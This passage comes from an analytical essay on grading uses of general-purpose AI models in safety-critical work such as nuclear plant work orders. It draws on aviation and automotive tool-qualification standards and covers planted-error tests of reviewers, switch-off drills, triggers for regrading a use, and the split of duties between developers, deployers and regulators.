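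The approach may also miss informal uses. NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026) records that the agency is preparing for plants that use condition monitoring to satisfy a regulatory requirement. People at the meeting also discussed the NRC's "regulatory hook", its legal basis for overseeing the technology on non-safety systems. The NRC might not review the same software at a plant that lets it influence which repairs come first but claims no regulatory credit for it.

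### Four questions about each use

A gate for general-purpose models could combine these methods into four questions about each use. This combination is an inference from the standards and the earlier cases, not a published proposal. But grading each use separately has published support. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) proposes deciding for every unit of work whether AI takes part, how engineers accept its output, and what they do if the evidence is insufficient.

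Tan tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI-written design program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was incomplete evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough, so the procedure sent the decision to an engineer instead of recording a pass. The demonstration shows that the bookkeeping is feasible, but a single trial by the method's own author can't show that the method makes engineering safer.

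*What happens if the output is wrong?* The answer should assume that nobody catches the error, just as nuclear engineers classify a pipe by assuming it has burst. Errors have to include failures to draw attention to a problem, such as a missing alert or an urgent request near the bottom of a list.

*Who would notice an error without the tool?* A good answer names a person or system and the separate evidence they would use. TUI's captain relied on a passenger count that came from the same faulty system as the weight. A second language model may also be a poor check, because it may make the same errors as the first. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated, and highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even across companies. DO-330 addresses part of this problem by requiring a program used to verify a tool at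 TQL-1 to TQL-4 to be qualified itself if nobody verifies its output, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms.

An organisation can measure c by planting wrong recommendations in reviewers' work. If the reviewers catch all 30 of 30 planted errors, the true share they miss is probably below 10%. This follows from a rule of thumb, also used by Tan, that if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, because catching 30 absurd mistakes is weak evidence that reviewers would catch a plausible one.

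*How soon would they notice?* An error counts as caught only if someone notices it before it does harm. If a monthly audit finds 90% of a tool's misses, but a third of those have already caused damage, the useful value of c is 60%. The time available is a few hours for a sepsis alert, but may be weeks for a slow leak.

Hospitals using Epic's sepsis software depended on it too much to try switching it off. A company can find out earlier whether its work could continue without a model by having one team work for a week without seeing the model's output. If that team falls far behind or makes many more mistakes, the model is no longer optional, regardless of the contract's terms. The drill also keeps people in practice in case the developer withdraws the model or a network fails.

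The answers could lead to three grades. A use would need only an entry in a register if its worst error would cause little harm. If an error could cause serious harm, the use would get a *light* grade as long as measurements showed that people or other systems caught nearly all errors in time, and that work could continue without the model. Any other use that could cause serious harm, including one whose checks had not been measured, would get a *strict* grade. The organisation would then need evidence of the model's accuracy in that job before using it, a tested fallback, and a named person with authority to stop it.

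The share of the model's misses that human checkers need to catch, c, depends on how many serious cases there are and how often the model misses them. A regulator could set a tolerable number of uncaught errors, and an organisation could then work out the c it needs from the earlier formula, N × m × (1 − c). A more accurate model would need a less perfect human check, which would give organisations a reason to choose better models.

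Such a gate would complement developers' existing safety frameworks, because a developer can't know before release which factory's staff will stop reading maintenance requests. But an AI company that relies on its own model to review important code or to watch other models for misbehaviour can answer all four questions itself.

### One model in three jobs

Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) lists work management automation as one of three key technologies for nuclear plants. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a plant writes 10,000 work orders a year, of which 200 are urgent because they concern equipment that might not work in an emergency. Planners working alone overlook 2% of the urgent orders, or four a year, while a language model overlooks 5%, or ten a year.

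As a *search aid*, the model finds similar past jobs while a planner reads each order and sets its priority. As a *pre-filled recommendation*, it fills in a priority, which a planner confirms or changes. As an *automatic filter*, it sends orders it classifies as routine to a queue that nobody reads until the repair is due.

| Use | Who could catch a miss | Urgent orders overlooked per year | If the model is off | Grade |
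|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search aid | Planner who reads and rates every order | About 4, perhaps fewer | Searches take longer | Light |
| Pre-filled recommendation | Planner who sees the model's rating first | 2 if planners catch 80% of its misses, 6 if they catch 40% | Planners rate orders themselves, if they are in practice | Strict until measurements justify light |
| Automatic filter | Nobody at the screening stage | 10 | Unread orders pile up | Strict |

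The pre-filled recommendation does better than planners alone only if the planners catch more than 60% of the model's misses, assuming they never overrule a correct urgent rating. In general, the break-even value of c, the share of the model's misses that planners catch, is 1 − h/m, where h is the share of urgent orders that people miss on their own and m is the share that the model misses. If a new model missed 1% of urgent orders, even the automatic filter would miss only two a year, fewer than the planners do. The gate should allow that improvement if the plant has evidence of it.

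That evidence takes time to collect. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses no more than the planners' 2%, the plant could test it on 150 urgent orders and require that it miss none. At 200 urgent orders a year, collecting that many would take nine months. The test would also reject many good models, since one with a true miss rate of 1% would pass only about 22% of the time. A test that used a larger sample and allowed a few misses would reject fewer of them. The plant could draw that sample from old work orders if experienced staff recheck which ones were urgent.

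How long a fault stays hidden matters as well as the numbers. If the filter misjudges a work order about a backup pump that the plant tests every three months, the fault would stay hidden for about six weeks on average, provided the test reliably reveals it. But if the plant replaces the quarterly test with condition monitoring software that reports faults by writing work orders, the same filter could also hide the warning that was supposed to expose its mistake.

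The plant would also struggle to switch off the filter. About 192 orders arrive each week, and reading them at five minutes each takes 16 hours. If the plant has kept only four hours of a planner's time for screening, 144 orders would go unread every week. A fallback procedure that assumes a full screening committee would no longer work.

A better arrangement might divide the orders by equipment. Suppose 3,000 of them, including 190 of the urgent ones, concern equipment that matters to safety. Planners read those 3,000 and overlook about 3.8 urgent orders a year. The filter handles the other 7,000, which include ten urgent orders, and overlooks 0.5. The total of 4.3 is close to the original four, although planners read 70% fewer orders. If they spent some of the saved time reading more carefully, the plant might become safer than before.

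The division depends on knowing which orders matter. A leaking office pipe is low-risk unless it runs above a room full of emergency pumps, and staff sometimes name the wrong piece of equipment in an order. The ten urgent orders in the example represent such cases. If there were 50, the filter would miss 2.5 a year instead of 0.5, so people should still read a sample of the orders it handles.

### When to grade a use again

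Some events change the answers to the four questions without changing a tool's official purpose. All five events in the table come from the earlier cases, and four have counterparts in existing engineering standards or recommendations. Using them together as triggers for AI models is again an inference.

| Event | Earlier case | Published counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Managers remove a human step | Utility D dropped its screening meeting and two rounds of pre-screening | DO-330 requires qualification when a tool replaces a step and nobody verifies its output |
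| Another system starts using the output | A passenger's title determined her assumed weight | After the 737 MAX crashes, reviewers recommended assessing "areas affecting a change" |
| A new group starts using the tool | Clinicians ask OpenEvidence about other people's specialties | ISO 26262 grades each use separately, including who uses the tool |
| The developer replaces the model | Alaska Airlines' 2023 update produced wrong weights | DO-330 requires an analysis of how the change affects the tool |
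| Managers relax another safeguard | Intervals for greasing and testing a part both grew before the crash of Flight 261 | None of these methods names it directly |

The FAA's guidance on DO-330 calls for an impact analysis when a tool or its operating environment changes. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that if only the environment changes, the manufacturer must show that the new one is equivalent to the old, or the qualification lapses. A change's significance depends on whether it affects how the tool's output supports certification, not on its size.

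Zietsman proposes a similar rule for the documents that govern AI systems, such as the written instructions a company gives a model. The proposal also promotes Zietsman's own framework, but the rule about the burden of proof comes from aviation and is useful without it. Under this rule, the power station whose planners read only the top 50 requests would have to show that the ranking was still safe to use in this way, whereas at present a critic would have to show that it wasn't.

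AI rules are vaguer. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that they often refer to a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when such a change requires a new evaluation. Under a dependence-based gate, a substantial change could be defined as one that might alter the answer to one of the four questions. Rewriting a model's greeting would not count, but telling it to leave low-priority items out of its summaries would.

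Developers release new models every few months, so retesting each one could take a lot of work. The plant in the example could reduce this work by keeping its test set of old orders and running each new model on it overnight. It couldn't reuse its measurement of c, because planners may know the old model's typical mistakes but not the new one's. To measure c again, it would need to insert a new set of errors that resembled the new model's mistakes.

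The FDA has a related arrangement for medical AI. As Zietsman describes it, a maker can define in advance which changes it may make to an algorithm and what performance would trigger a new submission. A customer could likewise approve future model updates in advance, provided they pass its saved tests.

A list of events will miss gradual inattention because no single event marks it. Zietsman suggests that documents should also expire after a fixed time, even if none of the listed events has occurred. A yearly test with planted errors would serve the same purpose and also show whether planners were still catching the model's mistakes.

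These conditions could form part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tan notes that other researchers published reusable templates for AI safety cases in 2026. A safety case for the pre-filled recommendation might include the claim that planners catch at least 80% of the model's misses within a week, along with the latest planted-error test as evidence and the date when that evidence expires. An inspector could then check a specific claim instead of a general assurance that a human is involved.

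### Who should do what

DO-330 already divides the work of qualifying a tool between its user and its developer. As Pothon describes it, the user decides whether the tool needs qualification and at what level, writes down what it must do, and checks that it works where staff will use it. The developer designs and tests it against those requirements. ISO 26262 also requires the company that uses a tool to classify it, because its classification depends on how it is used. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes a similar division for medical AI. Developers would track changes in the model's behaviour, while hospitals and other organisations would check that its role in their work was safe.

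Deployers of general-purpose models should therefore answer the four questions, since they know who reads the output and what happens next. They should also measure c, run the switch-off drills and reopen the grade after a trigger. A small clinic may not have staff who can do this, so professional bodies or insurers could provide ready-made tests for common uses.

Developers often can't see how customers use their models. Even a company that specialises in monitoring one plant's equipment can have this problem. In slides published with Iyengar's, the engineering firm Curtiss-Wright lists "Plant Operations are unknown" among the difficulties of its monitoring service. A developer with millions of users knows far less about each of them.

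Usage records give developers some clues about what depends on their models. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the records that major providers already produce for every request, including how much text went in and came out. If a customer goes from 200 requests a week during office hours to 10,000 every night, a program is probably sending them. The developer could then ask the customer whether anyone still reads the answers, without having to read them itself. But if a customer's staff have stopped checking the answers, the usage records may not change.

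A developer's main duty should be to give customers what they need to grade their own uses, including a list of the model's known weaknesses, warning before it is replaced, and access to the old version while they test the new one. When one customer reports a dangerous error, the developer should warn others who might be making the same mistake. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers' openness, has seven indicators on monitoring after release, covering matters such as bug bounties, incident reporting and feedback channels. It would be useful to add an indicator on how developers help customers recognise growing dependence.

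Some developers will refuse to share enough evidence, and DO-330 offers a sensible way to handle this. Pothon explains that a manufacturer that can't get the documents needed to qualify a tool at TQL-4 may still use it at TQL-5, but can't use its results to justify dropping other checks. Similarly, a power station could use an opaque model to recommend priorities as long as planners kept reading every order.

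A company can download an *open-weight* model, whose internal parameters are public, and use it without the developer's involvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes ways to trace such models, such as embedding a hidden pattern in the parameters. Tracing can identify the model after an accident but won't show that a factory has come to depend on it, so the deployer's duties matter even more.

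Regulators should decide which harms make a gate compulsory and how many uncaught errors they will tolerate. Their inspectors could start with questions like those in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which include how people use a model's output, why they use it that way, and how they measure how well people and the model perform together. Staff might answer, for example, that they stopped reading the low-priority outputs last spring. That change would be a trigger for the gate, and no test of the model would reveal it.

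Regulators are also well placed to compare incidents across companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information for monitoring released models: how organisations integrate them, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents or other effects follow. A useful incident report would connect all three by stating what the model got wrong, whether a person was supposed to check it, whether they did, and what exposed the error. Near misses should be reported too, because they show which check worked.

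### Cost and unnecessary restrictions

Drone makers have complained that aviation's tool qualification rules limit which programs they can use and hold back innovation. The Forum for Aeronautical Software replies that the rules look more daunting than they are, since most tools need only the lightest level of qualification and many need none. The forum represents users of these standards within the bodies that publish them, so it may be inclined to defend the standards. But its figures show that a graded system can spare most tools from the strictest requirements.

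Classifying the tools can be a lot of work. Wildmoser and colleagues report that a real set of car-development tools involves dozens of programs and hundreds of uses. Employees may find even more uses for a general-purpose model, from translating emails to drafting emergency procedures. A company couldn't write a safety case for each use, but it could stop at the first question for harmless ones and grade similar uses as a group, leaving far fewer to study carefully.

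Too strict a gate could also keep out tools that would prevent accidents. Curtiss-Wright, which sells monitoring software, describes a plant where the software detected that a bearing's oil was about 20°F hotter than normal. The control system showed an oil pump running, but the pump had stopped without setting off an alarm. Staff started another pump and the temperature fell. The vendor chose this success story, but it shows the kind of warning a plant could miss if approval took years.

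In that case the software added a check, and the plant kept its alarms and operators. If the software had failed, the plant would have been no worse off than before, so the software should qualify for a light grade or none. Strict requirements would apply only if the plant cut other monitoring because it trusted the software. If gating depends on which safeguards people remove, most useful tools can be deployed early, while they still only add to existing safeguards.

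Burdensome rules might drive staff to use models secretly. A planner could paste work orders into a chatbot on a personal phone, and the plant would have no record of it. This is a serious objection because the gate is supposed to find hidden dependence. The extent of secret use is also hard to measure, since it leaves few records. Organisations could reduce the temptation by approving low-risk uses the same day and not punishing staff who report existing uses. They would still have to forbid some uses, and some people would ignore them.

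### When people are worse than the model

A gate that always favours human review could lead to deaths where people are less accurate than the software. Aviation's DO-178C requires only that a tool provide "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. Pothon adds that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automation because tools may be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis.

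The same standard should apply to AI. If a model overlooks two urgent orders a year and planners overlook four, insisting on planners alone would mean two more overlooked orders each year. Having planners review the model's decisions might work better than either alone, but only if they rarely overrule it when it is right. The plant should test the arrangement it intends to use, rather than test the model alone and assume that human review improves the results.

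A model that makes fewer errors than the planners on average could still pose a greater risk. Its two misses could be more dangerous than the planners' four, so the comparison should weigh errors by the harm they could do. If a whole industry adopts the same model, it could also make the same mistake at many plants at once, so a regulator could reasonably ask for stronger evidence or a different kind of backup.

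### Privacy

Monitoring how people use a model can expose patients' records, trade secrets and employees' habits. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* warns that privacy and the separation of data between organisations may limit monitoring after release, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls for more research on balancing privacy with the ability to trace a model's use. A developer that read every customer's requests to find out what depends on its model would create a new danger, since one breach could reveal them all.

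The deployer can keep much of the necessary information to itself. A hospital could plant errors, check the results itself, and send the regulator only the model's version and job, the number of planted errors staff saw, the number they caught in time, and the date of the last switch-off drill. None of this identifies a patient or reveals what anyone typed.

A clinic that plants ten errors and catches all ten could still be missing about a quarter of such errors overall. Pooling results from similar clinics gives a more precise average but can hide a careless clinic among careful ones. An organisation could also inflate its results by planting obvious errors, so regulators might supply some of the test cases.

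Staff need protection too, because a planted-error test measures their performance. If managers punish individuals for missed errors, people will learn to recognise the tests without checking ordinary work any more carefully. Reporting results by team would reduce that pressure and suit the test's purpose, which is to find out whether the organisation still has an independent check rather than to blame individuals.
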